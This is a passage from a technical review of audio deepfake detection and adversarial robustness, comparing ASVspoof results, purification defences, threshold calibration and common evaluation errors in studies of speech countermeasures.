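The narrow gap is weak evidence that foundation models had largely solved the problem, because no attacker adapted a filter to a submitted system. The organisers had finished the filtered recordings before the teams submitted their detectors, whereas the entrants could submit up to four times a day during a practice phase and see their results on part of the test set. The Malafide experiment shows how much tuning a filter on its target can matter. Filters tuned on other detectors raised the wav2vec 2.0 detector's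 EER to 3.6% at most, while one tuned on that detector raised it to 12.3%. We would expect a narrow gap if the filters transferred badly to the new models, whether or not those models would resist a filter tuned on them.

The seven attacks therefore test performance against unfamiliar adversarial changes, not adaptive ones. They extend the ASVspoof record to a new kind of attack but keep its design.

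### A benchmark of twelve detectors

In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) compared twelve detectors on five datasets. They trained the detectors on three of these, excluding ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake, a collection of vocoder output. Six detectors process the raw waveform and six process spectrograms, and none is built on a foundation model. The researchers attacked them with four simple edits (shifting the pitch, median filtering, adding noise and rounding the samples) and four methods that use the detector to compute a change to the audio.

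The results for the spectrogram detectors are hard to trust. For one of them, the study lists an EER of 21% beside an AUC of 0.57, but an EER of 21% guarantees an AUC of at least 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62. On ASVspoof 5, each of the six also has identical results under all four computed attacks, although the attacks work quite differently. The figures for the raw-waveform detectors look much sounder. These are their EERs, with the computed attacks averaged over the five datasets:

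| Detector | ASVspoof 5, unaltered | WaveFake, unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 36% | 10% | 49% | 68% | 25% | 24% |
| R5 | 39% | 38% | 40% | 91% | 53% | 44% |
| R6 | 48% | 42% | 71% | 93% | 69% | 59% |
| R2 | 46% | 47% | 92% | 94% | 56% | 42% |
| R3 | 45% | 49% | 59% | 94% | 39% | 49% |
| R4 | 48% | 48% | 62% | 86% | 53% | 51% |

R1 and R5 did best on the two unfamiliar datasets. R1 was also the most resistant to three of the four computed attacks, and R5 to the fourth. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the two detectors' better modelling of how speech changes over time. The other four detectors did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar datasets, so their ranking there is meaningless. R6 did best of these four on WaveFake but was the worst of all six under two of the attacks.

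PGD defeated every detector, but the attack settings make it hard to say how realistic that result is. FGSM could change a sample by as much as 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, a hundred times the limit that Chen and colleagues mostly used for speaker recognition. Uddin and colleagues found that the altered recordings stay close to the originals, but for FGSM and PGD they measured only the gentlest settings.

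Simple edits were almost as harmful as some of the computed attacks. Adding noise, which requires no search for a weakness, raised the average EER of the raw-waveform detectors from 30% to 47%. As with Malacopula, altering a fake can also make it easier to recognise. Median filtering lowered the EER of three of the six detectors, with R1's falling from 21% to 12%.

Uddin and colleagues then trained R1 and R5 on altered recordings. After this training, their average EER under attack was 28%, compared with 24% on unaltered recordings before it. That is a large recovery, but the test used the same kinds of attack as the training, so it may not extend to other attacks.

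### Cleaning the audio without cleaning up the fake

The first defences for countermeasures came soon after the first attacks. *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (2020) applied smoothing and adversarial training to two detectors from the 2019 competition. Purification came later. In speech recognition, a purifier can discard everything except the words, but a countermeasure depends on faint traces of synthesis. A purifier that turns its input into clean, natural speech might remove those traces along with the attacker's change.

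*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, published in October 2026 by Kayhan and Yan, tries to avoid this by purifying strongly only when there is a reason to. The method has three steps:

1. Purify the recording lightly and compare the countermeasure's scores before and after.
2. If the score has hardly moved, pass the original recording to the countermeasure.
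3. If it has dropped by more than a threshold set on ordinary recordings, purify the original much more strongly and score the result.

The idea is that adversarial changes are fragile, so even light cleaning greatly shifts the score of an altered fake. Kayhan and Yan also trained their diffusion model on genuine and spoofed speech so that it would not learn to rebuild every recording as genuine.

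Kayhan and Yan measured how purification strength affects AASIST. Purifying every recording moderately gave an EER of 1.9% on ordinary speech and fakes and 20.8% under a PGD attack. Purifying every recording strongly raised these to 6.3% and 24.4%, while applying the same strong setting only to flagged recordings gave 2.3% and 9.3%. Kayhan and Yan attribute the worse results to damage to ordinary recordings and the loss of spoofing traces. The loss of spoofing traces can't account for much of the difference under attack, because the selective method purifies most of the altered fakes just as strongly and mainly spares the genuine speech. Strong purification apparently made genuine recordings look suspicious, which is a different fault from making fakes look genuine.

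The method was compared with nine others on the ASVspoof 2019 test, first against attackers who ignored the defence and then against attackers who included it in their calculations. In both cases, PGD could change each sample by up to 0.005.

| Detector | Defence | EER, no attack | EER, attacker ignores defence | EER, attacker knows defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | None | 1.17% | 61.92% | 64.17% |
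| AASIST | Rounding | 4.08% | 4.08% | 16.67% |
| AASIST | Same purification for every input | 4.11% | 9.17% | 26.67% |
| AASIST | Selective purification | 1.83% | 4.25% | 25.00% |
| RawGAT-ST | None | 1.25% | 21.04% | 23.33% |
| RawGAT-ST | Rounding | 2.17% | 9.16% | 20.00% |
| RawGAT-ST | Same purification for every input | 3.17% | 9.25% | 14.17% |
| RawGAT-ST | Selective purification | 1.67% | 4.33% | 13.33% |

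Selective purification did better than uniform purification in every column, but most of its advantage disappeared once the attacker knew about it. Informed attackers kept the change in score just below the threshold, so the method flagged only about a third of their recordings, down from more than 90%. The last column covers only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so the 1.67-point lead over uniform purification on AASIST amounts to about two recordings of each kind.

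The informed attack was probably also too weak. It took 20 steps, averaged over eight random runs per step, and computed the gradient as if the purifier did nothing. Chen and colleagues needed far more runs against FeCo, and an approximate gradient made the vocoder defence in Joshi's study look much stronger than it was. Rounding's first place on AASIST is also suspicious, since informed attackers had defeated it in earlier tests. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more runs might increase the losses.

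The method is also slow. For AASIST, the light purification took six seconds per recording on a professional graphics card, and the strong purification took another 42 seconds. Every caller would have to wait for the light purification.

### How an EER can hide a successful attack

In the same experiments, a Carlini-Wagner attack on RawGAT-ST, a relative of AASIST, got 97.9% of the altered fakes past the detector's existing threshold. The EER under that attack was only 20.7%, because the attack pushed most fakes past the threshold but left them scoring below most genuine recordings. A bank using the detector would accept nearly every altered fake until it noticed the attack and raised its threshold.

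EERs understate how much adversarial attacks harm a detector in use. ASVspoof 5 introduced actDCF to expose the same problem with ordinary fakes, and studies of adversarial attacks could report actDCF too.

### Whether the two kinds of resistance go together

Detectors that are good at catching unfamiliar synthesisers may also resist adversarial changes better, and the evidence for this is strongest among the worst detectors. In the Malafide study, RawNet2 had the highest EER of the three detectors both before and after filtering, except with filters tuned on the wav2vec 2.0 detector, where its EER was a close second highest. In the 2025 benchmark, the two detectors that performed best on new datasets also performed best under attack, but the benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule because it covered only six detectors, four of them close to guessing.

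Among good detectors, performance on ordinary fakes has little connection with performance under attack. AASIST and RawGAT-ST had almost the same EER on the 2019 test, 1.17% and 1.25%. PGD raised AASIST's EER to 61.9% and RawGAT-ST's to 21.0%, even though Kayhan and Yan gave the attack on RawGAT-ST five times as many steps. In the Malafide study, AASIST did slightly better than the wav2vec 2.0 detector on unaltered fakes and slightly worse against a filter tuned on it. The four countermeasures that Dehdashtian and colleagues tested were also almost equally good on one synthesiser's ordinary fakes, but differed widely on those chosen by a search.

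In the first experiment, from 2019, the large LCNN was the best of the three detectors on new synthesisers, but how well it resisted adversarial attacks compared with the other two depended on the attack. It was the most resistant to PGD at the two lower limits, but the least resistant to PGD at the highest limit and to FGSM at the middle limit (36.5%, against 34.7% for the small LCNN and 24.9% for SENet).

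The comparison between the closed and open conditions of ASVspoof 5 covers far more systems and suggests a connection, since entries built on foundation models did better on both ordinary and filtered fakes. But nobody tuned those filters against the entries, so the result supports a link between performance on two kinds of unfamiliar attack. It does not show whether the same entries would resist an attacker with access to them.

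Most of the other comparisons use the 2019 test to measure how well detectors handle unfamiliar synthesisers, but it is a poor measure of that. Zhang and colleagues found that AASIST owed much of its good score on the test to silence, and there is no reason why relying on silence should protect a detector against a small change to the waveform.

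## Which evaluation errors appear in both records

The uneven silence in the 2019 data is one of several faults in how ASVspoof tested detectors. Studies of adversarial defences share many of these faults, sometimes in a different form.

| Error | In ASVspoof | Corrected later? | Adversarial-defence studies that share it | Studies that avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test attacks closely resemble training attacks | 2015: four of five new attacks shared a vocoder with the training attacks | Mostly, in ASVspoof 5 | Li and colleagues; Uddin and colleagues | Villalba and colleagues |
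| An average hides the worst attack | 2015: ranking by the mean of ten EERs | Partly: results for single attacks are public, but one overall figure still decides the ranking | Chen and colleagues, in their summary score; Joshi and colleagues | Eisenhofer and colleagues |
| Evaluators choose the threshold after seeing the test data | All editions before ASVspoof 5 | Partly: ASVspoof 5 reports actDCF but ranks by minDCF | Yang and colleagues; Villalba and colleagues | *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, for its detector |
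| The data give away the label | Zeros in 2017, silence in 2019 | Partly: corrected 2017 data; hidden recordings without silence in 2021 | Hussain and colleagues and Kühne and colleagues, through repeated target sentences | Chen and colleagues, for file format |
| No attacker knows the defence | Every edition | No: ASVspoof 5 used only surrogates | Kühne and colleagues | Chen and colleagues; Hussain and colleagues; Eisenhofer and colleagues |
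| One dataset or model stands for all | 2015, 2019 and most of 2021: one studio collection | Partly: almost 2,000 speakers in ASVspoof 5, all reading aloud | Hussain and colleagues; Kühne and colleagues | Uddin and colleagues |

### Familiar attacks in the test

ASVspoof 5 nearly removed the first error. None of its test attacks appeared in the training or development data, although A20 and A23 were filtered versions of synthesisers that entrants could study during development.

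Developers of adversarial defences still make this error often. Carlini and colleagues call it dangerous to train and test on the same attack, even the strongest one known, because the defence may be fitted to that attack. They also see little use in testing several near-identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD, which differ only in where the search starts. Joshi's team trained a recogniser on PGD and tested it on BIM, so its 39% accuracy against BIM is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks. Its 33% accuracy against the least-energy attack is better evidence.

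Long lists of attacks can also look more varied than they are. Chen and colleagues first tested their transformations against 22 attack settings, but twelve of these were PGD, or PGD with a different loss function, run for between 10 and 100 steps. At 100 steps, accuracy under both versions was 81.2% with the random noise transformation, and 67.2% and 65.0% with rounding. Similarly, the 2015 organisers counted S6 to S9 as four new attacks, although all four used a familiar vocoder.

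### The average attack and the chosen attack

A defence's published score is usually an average over attacks, but an attacker can choose among them. Let e(a, x) equal 1 if attack a fools the system on recording x, and 0 if it fails. A study can then report three success rates:

- **Mean over attacks:** the average over a of [the average over x of e(a, x)]
- **Worst single attack:** the maximum over a of [the average over x of e(a, x)]
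- **Best attack for each recording:** the average over x of [the maximum over a of e(a, x)]

The mean can never exceed the worst single attack, which can never exceed the rate with the best attack for each recording. Here is an invented example with ten recordings:

| Attack | Recordings it fools | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 20% |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 30% |
| C | 5 | 10% |

The three attacks have a mean success rate of 20%, and the most effective one succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who tries all three on each recording fools the system on recordings 1 to 5, a success rate of 50%.

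Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for testing models against adversarial examples, shows that even the strongest attack's success rate can greatly understate how often an attacker could succeed by choosing a different attack for each recording. If each of 100 attacks fools a different one of 100 recordings, every attack has a 1% success rate, but an attacker who chooses the right one for each recording always succeeds. Goodfellow therefore recommends combining all the attacks into one and reporting its success rate.

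The summary score that Chen and colleagues use is an average of the misleading kind. It combines accuracy on ordinary speech, B, with mean accuracy over all 22 attack settings, M:

score = 2 × B × M / (B + M)

Average smoothing has a B of 98.1% and an M of 25.0%, which gives a score of 39.8%, but its accuracy was zero under 13 of the 22 settings. An attacker who picked any of those 13 would have succeeded every time, even without knowing about the defence.

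A fair comparison needs attacks with the same limit on the change. Kenansville, for example, left a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 dB, against about 31 dB for PGD, so an average or a maximum over the two mixes loud changes with quiet ones. Among the tests of adversarial training, seven attack settings shared the limit of 0.002. These are the accuracies:

| Defence | Mean over the seven | Worst of the seven | After tuning PGD to the defence |
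|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 67.7% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training with FeCo | 92.9% | 85.5% | 60.6% |

The last column covers 1,000 of the 2,887 recordings. Using the strongest listed attack instead of the mean lowers FeCo's result by 7 points, and tuning the attack lowers it by another 25. The result for the strongest listed attack is a better estimate than the mean, but it covers only attacks that somebody has tried.

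An ASVspoof average can also hide a detector's failure on a single attack. In 2015, System D had an EER of 26% on one attack but averaged 2.6% over ten. Later editions pooled the scores, which applies one threshold to every attack but still averages over them. The organisers' tables for single attacks come closer to what an attacker could achieve. A closer estimate would keep, for each victim, only the fake that the detector scored as most likely to be genuine. Dehdashtian's team ran a search of this kind on one synthesiser's output and raised the detector's miss rate from 17% to 81%.

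The mean is the right figure if attacks arrive in known proportions and nobody chooses among them. That might be true of the fakes circulating on a video site, but not of a fraudster who can test fakes before calling a bank. Goodfellow concedes that real attackers may have too little time to try everything, or may lose their account after a few failures. But an attacker with a private copy of the system can test fakes on it and send only the best one.

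Even the rate computed with the best attack for each recording is an average over recordings. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that 90% accuracy under attack does not show which inputs are easiest to attack. It proposes searching for the weakest cases and reporting how severe they are separately from how many there are. For a bank, the weakest cases might be a few customers whose accounts are much easier to break into than average.

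### Two ways to get a threshold wrong

The 2015 ranking used a separate threshold for each of the ten attacks. When Wu and colleagues used a single threshold for all ten, the EERs rose by 64.9% on average, so an averaged EER of 2% would typically become about 3.3%. Systems A and B kept the top two places, but C and D changed order, and System I overtook four others. System O was the only entry whose EER fell, because its team had submitted yes-or-no decisions instead of scores.

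The 64.9% increase comes from differences between attacks. Suppose genuine recordings score between 0 and 10, one synthesiser's fakes score around −4, and a second synthesiser's fakes score between 0 and 3. A threshold of −1 rejects all of the first synthesiser's fakes and no genuine speech, so the EER for that synthesiser alone is 0%. The second synthesiser needs a threshold of about 2, which also rejects some genuine speech. A shared threshold must either reject some genuine speech too or accept more of the second synthesiser's fakes. No rescaling of the scores can fix this, because the pooled EER depends only on how the scores rank the recordings.

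The threshold problem in ASVspoof 5 was different and much easier to fix. In the open condition, team T45's system had the lowest minDCF, meaning it separated genuine from fake speech better than any other entry when each used its best threshold. At the threshold set in advance, −0.64, it did no better than a system that accepts everything.

T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues think each was probably an estimate of how likely the recording was to be genuine. All the scores were above the threshold of −0.64, so the system accepted every recording, genuine or fake, which gives a cost of 1.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0.

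The repair is to convert each probability y into a log-odds score:

s = log(y / (1 − y))

| Probability y | Score s | Decision at −0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | Accept |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | Reject |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | Reject |

After the conversion, the fixed threshold corresponds to a probability of 1/2.9, or about 0.34, and recordings that score below it fail. The conversion keeps the recordings in the same order, so the EER and the minDCF do not change. Wang and colleagues varied the assumed share of fakes from 0.1% to 99.9% and computed the matching threshold each time. Over much of that range, T45's system did no better before the conversion than a detector that accepts everything or rejects everything. The conversion greatly improved its results and brought them close to the best that any rescaling could achieve.

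The conversion is not always exact, because the log-odds of a probability equal the log-likelihood ratio that the threshold assumes plus the log of the ratio of genuine to fake speech that the network learned to expect. The ASVspoof 5 training set has 18,797 genuine recordings and 163,560 fakes. A network that learned to expect those proportions would give scores about 2.2 too low, and its developers would have to weight the two classes or add the difference back.

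Team T27 used a more general method, which fits a scale and an offset:

s′ = a × s + b

Logistic regression fits a and b on recordings with known labels so that s′ behaves like a log-likelihood ratio. Speaker-verification researchers routinely use this method. T27's system had a slightly worse minDCF than T45's but a much better actDCF.

Wang and colleagues also report a measure called Cllr, which penalises misleading scores over all thresholds at once:

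Cllr = ½ × [the average over genuine recordings of log₂(1 + e^(−s)) + the average over fakes of log₂(1 + e^s)]

A detector that always gives a score of 0 has a Cllr of ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 bit, which is no better than tossing a coin. T27 had a Cllr of 0.2, while some of the other leading systems were close to 1. In the closed condition, T32 had the lowest minDCF and EER, but T24 had the lowest Cllr and actDCF. The winner depended on the choice of measure in both conditions. The organisers encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them, and they say future editions may rank entries by a measure that rewards calibration.

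### Thresholds in detectors of adversarial audio

Developers of adversarial audio detectors face the same choice and handle it unevenly. Yang's team reported only the AUC for the temporal-dependency check. AUC needs no threshold, but it doesn't show how the check would perform at any particular one. Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how many ordinary inputs a detector rejects at each threshold. Hussain and colleagues published such curves for WaveGuard, and on two of the fixed targeted attacks, every transformation caught nearly all the adversarial recordings without flagging any ordinary ones.

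They also reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which they chose on a separate set of 50 adversarial and ordinary recordings. This is better than choosing it on the test set. However, they picked the strength of most transformations by how well it worked against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was also one of the four test attacks. This in effect tuned the detector to part of the test.

Kühne and colleagues used 10% of their recordings to choose the threshold and tested on the other 90%, but both parts came from the same attack and the same recogniser. They set the threshold at a 57% difference between the transcripts, and values from 55% to 59% changed accuracy by only about one point. A larger problem is that half the recordings were adversarial, and the threshold was chosen to maximise accuracy on that mix. With medium-length sentences, the detector caught 94% of attacks and flagged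 19% of ordinary recordings. If 50 recordings in 1,000 were attacks, the share of fakes that ASVspoof 5 assumed, it would catch 47 of them and flag about 180 of the 950 harmless ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

Other developers fix the share of ordinary recordings they are willing to reject. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor* sets its detector to flag 1% of them. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) describes a detector that uses copies of the recogniser saved after each of 70 rounds of training. At preset rejection rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, it caught 95.7%, 96.2% and 96.8% of successful SMACK attacks, which change the rhythm and intonation of speech.

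The ASVspoof 5 cost can be worked out for these detectors too, with attacks in the place of fakes:

| Detector | Ordinary recordings flagged | Attacks missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühne and colleagues, short sentences | 24% | 2% | 0.48 |
| Kühne and colleagues, medium sentences | 19% | 6% | 0.42 |
| *From Pixels to Trajectory*, preset 1% | 1% | 4.3% | 0.06 |
| *From Pixels to Trajectory*, preset 5% | 5% | 3.2% | 0.13 |
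| *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, diffusion mix | 1% | 3.4% | 0.05 |

The detectors faced different attacks on different systems, so we can't use these costs to rank them. The costs do show how much the false alarm rate matters, because each percentage point of false alarms adds nearly twice as much to the cost as a percentage point of missed attacks.

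The low costs also depend on a false-alarm rate preset at 1% staying at 1% on new speech. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* warns that detection thresholds may vary between models and kinds of input, and gives this as a reason to purify every recording instead. A decision rule can fail badly on new speech, as it did when networks trained by Villalba's team labelled 69% of ordinary LibriSpeech recordings as attacks. Those false alarms alone would give a cost of 1.9 × 0.69 = 1.31, which is higher than the cost of having no detector.

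Purification has the same problem, because the verifier behind the purifier still needs a threshold. The study's EERs under attack depend on resetting that threshold for each combination of attack and purifier. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which studies adversarial audio played through loudspeakers, more realistically counts an attack as successful if the score passes a threshold that the system fixed beforehand. The FAKEBOB attack begins by estimating the system's threshold.

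### Giveaways in adversarial test sets

No one appears to have checked adversarial test sets for accidental cues as thoroughly as Müller's and Zhang's teams checked the ASVspoof data. The clearest candidate for such a cue is the choice of target sentences. Kühne and colleagues used one target for each sentence length, such as "open all doors" for the short ones, and Hussain and colleagues used four phrases in total. A program that searched the transcript for these phrases would catch every successful targeted attack without analysing any sound.

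Both detectors only compare transcripts, so they don't take this route, but a detector trained on such recordings might, just as the ASVspoof detectors learned the length of silences. The small number of targets also makes the results less general, because how much a transcript changes after purification depends partly on the sentence the attacker was aiming for.

*NCCR* (2025) describes the closest match to the silence problem, a detector called MEH-FEST. It relies on adversarial changes spreading across a recording rather like white noise, so that they stand out in pauses and at high frequencies, where ordinary speech has little energy. Unlike the uneven silences of 2019, this cue comes from the attack itself, so using it is legitimate. But the attacker can remove it by leaving the pauses untouched, much as Zhang's team defeated countermeasures by pasting genuine silence onto fakes. The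 cue also depends on quiet recordings, since a customer's call from a busy street may have as much noise in the pauses as an attack would add.

File formats may also reveal which files are attacks, as the planted MP3 compression showed for spoofing. Chen and colleagues saved every adversarial example as ordinary 16-bit audio before testing it, because rounding the samples can destroy an attack. Doing so also removes one easy way to tell altered files from untouched ones.

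### One collection or one model

ASVspoof 5 replaced studio speech with recordings from far more speakers and microphones, but every speaker is reading in the style of an audiobook. Wang and colleagues describe reliance on a single source as a recurring criticism of the series, but they defend it for training because detectors that learn from uniform genuine speech are more likely to pick up traces of spoofing than differences between recordings. They would mix sources in the test data.

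After the contest, the organisers asked teams from the top five in the open condition to score 6,000 recordings from each of several older collections, and four agreed. Their equal error rates (EERs) were between 3.3% and 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 but above 10% on every older collection, except for T43's 6.9% on In-the-Wild. Two teams exceeded 18% on the 2021 telephone data, and no team did much better than the others overall.

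Tests of speech-recognition defences have been even narrower. WaveGuard's main results come from the same 100 Common Voice recordings that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2018. Kühne and colleagues point out that two other detection studies, including Yang's, also relied on 100 recordings from that collection. Their own tests used 900 recordings, but with the same collection, attack and recogniser.

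In speaker recognition, Chen and colleagues took all their recordings from LibriSpeech, another audiobook collection. They tested the transformations alone on one model and adversarial training on another. *NCCR* uses the same software platform and a LibriSpeech split of the same size, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. Chen's team tested only identification and expected similar results for verification. Joshi's defences did much worse on verification, which makes that expectation doubtful.

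### Errors on one side only

Some defences only hide the gradient, as Athalye's team found with images. This fault, called gradient masking, has no counterpart in ASVspoof. The competition's attackers do not follow an entry's gradient, so an entrant gains nothing by hiding it. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to spot the problem in a defence:

- An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who can only query the system.
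- Doubling the number of search steps should not increase the success rate.
- Allowing a larger change should always help the attacker.
- An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed eventually.

One of Chen's results fails the last test. Adversarial training with FeCo kept 96% accuracy against a least-energy attack that had no limit on how much it could change the audio, so the attack must have been too weak. The team's stronger version succeeded. For attacks without a limit, Carlini and colleagues would report the size of the change needed instead of a success rate. By that measure, FeCo still made attacks harder, but the 96% accuracy should not count as evidence of this.

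ASVspoof has its own problem with foundation models, which may have been trained on recordings of the test speakers. The organisers banned such overlap, but Wang and colleagues expect it to become harder to avoid as models are trained on more public speech.

### Same error, different failure

All six errors in the table occur in both fields, but only three have led to much the same failure in both. None of these three failures required anyone to study the detector. A detector trained on BIM examples could not recognise JSMA examples, just as most countermeasures missed S10. The attack-labelling networks misclassified new genuine speech as attacks, as countermeasures did in the 2021 deepfake task. When adversarial examples came from an unfamiliar verifier, the detector's scores shifted away from its fixed threshold, a milder version of T45's problem.

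Averages mislead in both fields. Anyone who looked at the separate EERs in the organisers' results could see the attack that beat System D. In Joshi's study, however, a better summary of the first results would not have revealed the attack that defeated the vocoder defence, because that attack did not exist until the researchers computed exact gradients.

Adjusting a threshold also helps less against attackers who know it. Rescaling corrected T45's scores because the fakes had already been made and could not change in response. In Kayhan and Yan's experiment, attackers who knew the threshold kept most of their recordings just below it, and they could have done the same with a new one.

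The giveaways are harder to compare because adversarial researchers have found so few, though they may rarely have looked. ASVspoof has never corrected the error of leaving out an informed attacker, so none of its five editions shows how a detector performs against one.

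## Whether broader training data removes the problem

The detectors that failed on S10, A17 and the 2021 deepfake data were mostly small, and their training data came from one narrow collection. If those limits caused the failures, detectors built on foundation models should cope with new fakes. By the same reasoning, speech recognisers trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio should be harder to attack. Researchers have tested both expectations, but never in the same experiment.

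### From the closed to the open condition

The best stand-alone detector in the closed condition of ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 8.61%, and the best in the open condition had 2.59%. Several teams entered both conditions, so their results in the two can be compared using the 2024 overview by Wang and colleagues, which ranks systems by minDCF.

| Team | EER, closed | Rank, closed | EER, open | Rank, open |
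|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 14.33% | 4 | 2.59% | 1 |
| T27 | 26.17% | 21 | 3.42% | 3 |
| T23 | 20.13% | 9 | 4.16% | 4 |
| T13 | 14.75% | 5 | 4.50% | 6 |
| T06 | 28.41% | 24 | 5.02% | 7 |
| T46 | 20.45% | 8 | 9.36% | 23 |
| T47 | 9.18% | 2 | 9.18% | 26 |

T47 used no pre-trained model. Its EER and minDCF were the same in the closed and open conditions, so it probably submitted the same system to both. It fell from second place in the closed condition to 26th in the open condition because other teams had improved. Of the 25 teams above it in the open condition, 16 described their systems, and all 16 used a pre-trained model.

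The open condition allowed extra training data as well as pre-training, so pre-training may not account for all the gains. T45, for example, added output from other speech synthesisers. But silence at the start and end of recordings can't explain the gains, because the organisers removed it from the test set.

### Why pre-training on genuine speech helps

Developers pre-train models such as wav2vec 2.0 on unlabelled recordings, hiding stretches of the audio so that the model learns to work out the missing parts from the rest. XLS-R, a model in this family, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. To build a countermeasure, a developer adds a small classifier and trains it on speech labelled genuine or fake, sometimes adjusting the large model as well.

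Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, attribute the poor generalisation of older detectors to training from scratch on a few synthesisers, which teaches a network the traces of those synthesisers' vocoders. A pre-trained network already represents speech in general, and no particular attack influenced that representation. Its early layers mainly capture the sound itself, the middle layers capture pronunciation and rhythm, and the late layers capture the language. Vocoder traces show up best in the early and middle layers, while unnatural rhythm or phrasing shows up later.

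Beheshti and colleagues trained a small classifier on each of XLS-R's 24 layers, ranked the layers, and built a detector from four of them without altering XLS-R. After training on 2019 ASVspoof data, the detector had an EER of 4.94% on In-the-Wild, compared with 34.8% for AASIST. The comparison favours the new detector because the researchers ranked the layers by their accuracy on six test collections, including In-the-Wild. They also found that results on familiar data did not reliably show which layers would generalise, and developers have only familiar data before new attacks arrive.

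The amount of speech a model was pre-trained on matters less than the task it learned. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) put the same classifier on five pre-trained models and trained each on the 2019 data. On In-the-Wild, the largest version of XLS-R had an EER of 4.78%, a version with about a third as many parameters had 13.42%, and WavLM had 15.14%. Whisper's audio encoder had 25.70%, although OpenAI trained Whisper on an enormous amount of speech. Whisper learned to transcribe, and a model can do that while discarding most details of the voice other than the words. That may be why it makes a poor starting point for a countermeasure.

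### The open-condition systems on older collections

The 2026 evaluation by Wang and colleagues lists separate EERs for the four leading open-condition systems that the organisers tested on samples of older collections.

| Test collection | T27 | T36 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 3.37% | 4.23% | 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 17.33% | 16.27% | 16.73% | 26.63% |
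| ASVspoof 2021, telephone and internet calls | 18.7% | 15.73% | 13.13% | 25.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.63% | 11.57% | 14.87% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 13.37% | 14.71% | 10.2% | 6.85% |

None of the four systems was consistently best. T43 was by far the best on In-the-Wild and by far the worst on the 2019 data and the 2021 calls. T27 led narrowly on ASVspoof 5, but T23 and T36 did slightly better on average across the other five collections.

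The older fakes are not inherently harder to detect. The organisers' two simple baselines, trained on the 2019 data, had EERs of 8.09% and 9.57% on that year's full test, while the four modern systems had EERs between 16% and 27% on the sample of it they were given. Most of the drop in performance must therefore come from differences between the collections, as Müller and colleagues found for the 2021 data.

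Unfamiliar genuine speech probably contributed, because the earlier editions used studio recordings and ASVspoof 5 did not. Lopez and colleagues saw the effect in the opposite direction. One of their detectors, trained without ASVspoof 5 data, had an EER of 19.26% on a sample of the ASVspoof 5 test. It recognised the fakes from every attack almost perfectly but made errors on genuine recordings, some of which the organisers had compressed heavily.

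### What mixing the training sets improved

The organisers also trained a detector, built on wav2vec 2.0, on every combination of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets, and tested each version on 14 collections. The table gives the EERs for five of the seven combinations and eight of the collections.

| Test collection | 2019 only | ASVspoof 5 only | 2015 and 5 | 2019 and 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
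| In-the-Wild | 10.68% | 2.50% | 2.01% | 2.54% | 3.06% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 6.35% | 8.13% | 8.83% | 5.54% | 3.89% |
| ASVspoof 2021, calls | 8.86% | 10.21% | 10.55% | 8.29% | 7.28% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 4.58% | 5.20% | 3.42% | 2.45% | 1.80% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.86% | 10.55% | 12.18% | 9.06% | 11.67% |
| Sonar | 33.03% | 25.59% | 15.48% | 26.25% | 25.64% |
| Codecfake | 34.10% | 21.68% | 25.88% | 24.57% | 25.09% |
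| ADD 2022, track 1 | 33.90% | 24.13% | 25.17% | 26.98% | 26.07% |
| All 14 pooled | 21.84% | 15.20% | 12.65% | 13.85% | 14.09% |

Mixing training sets helped most on the ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 tests, where using all three sets gave the lowest EERs. Those tests share their main source of genuine speech with two of the training sets. Across all 14 collections, the best mixture was the 2015 data with ASVspoof 5, and adding the 2019 data raised the pooled EER from 12.65% to 14.09%.

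The EER stayed above 20% on two collections, Codecfake and ADD 2022, whatever the mixture of training data. Codecfake contains the output of neural audio codecs, which compress speech and rebuild it with a neural network. ADD 2022 comes from a series of Mandarin competitions that introduced varied background noise. On both, the detector trained on ASVspoof 5 alone did best, and adding older data made it worse.

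More training data may not settle the codec cases, because researchers disagree about how to label them. ASVspoof 5 labels genuine speech as genuine even after compression by the neural codec Encodec, but other researchers train detectors to treat such recordings as fake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a fake needs discussion, since neural codecs leave traces like those of vocoders.

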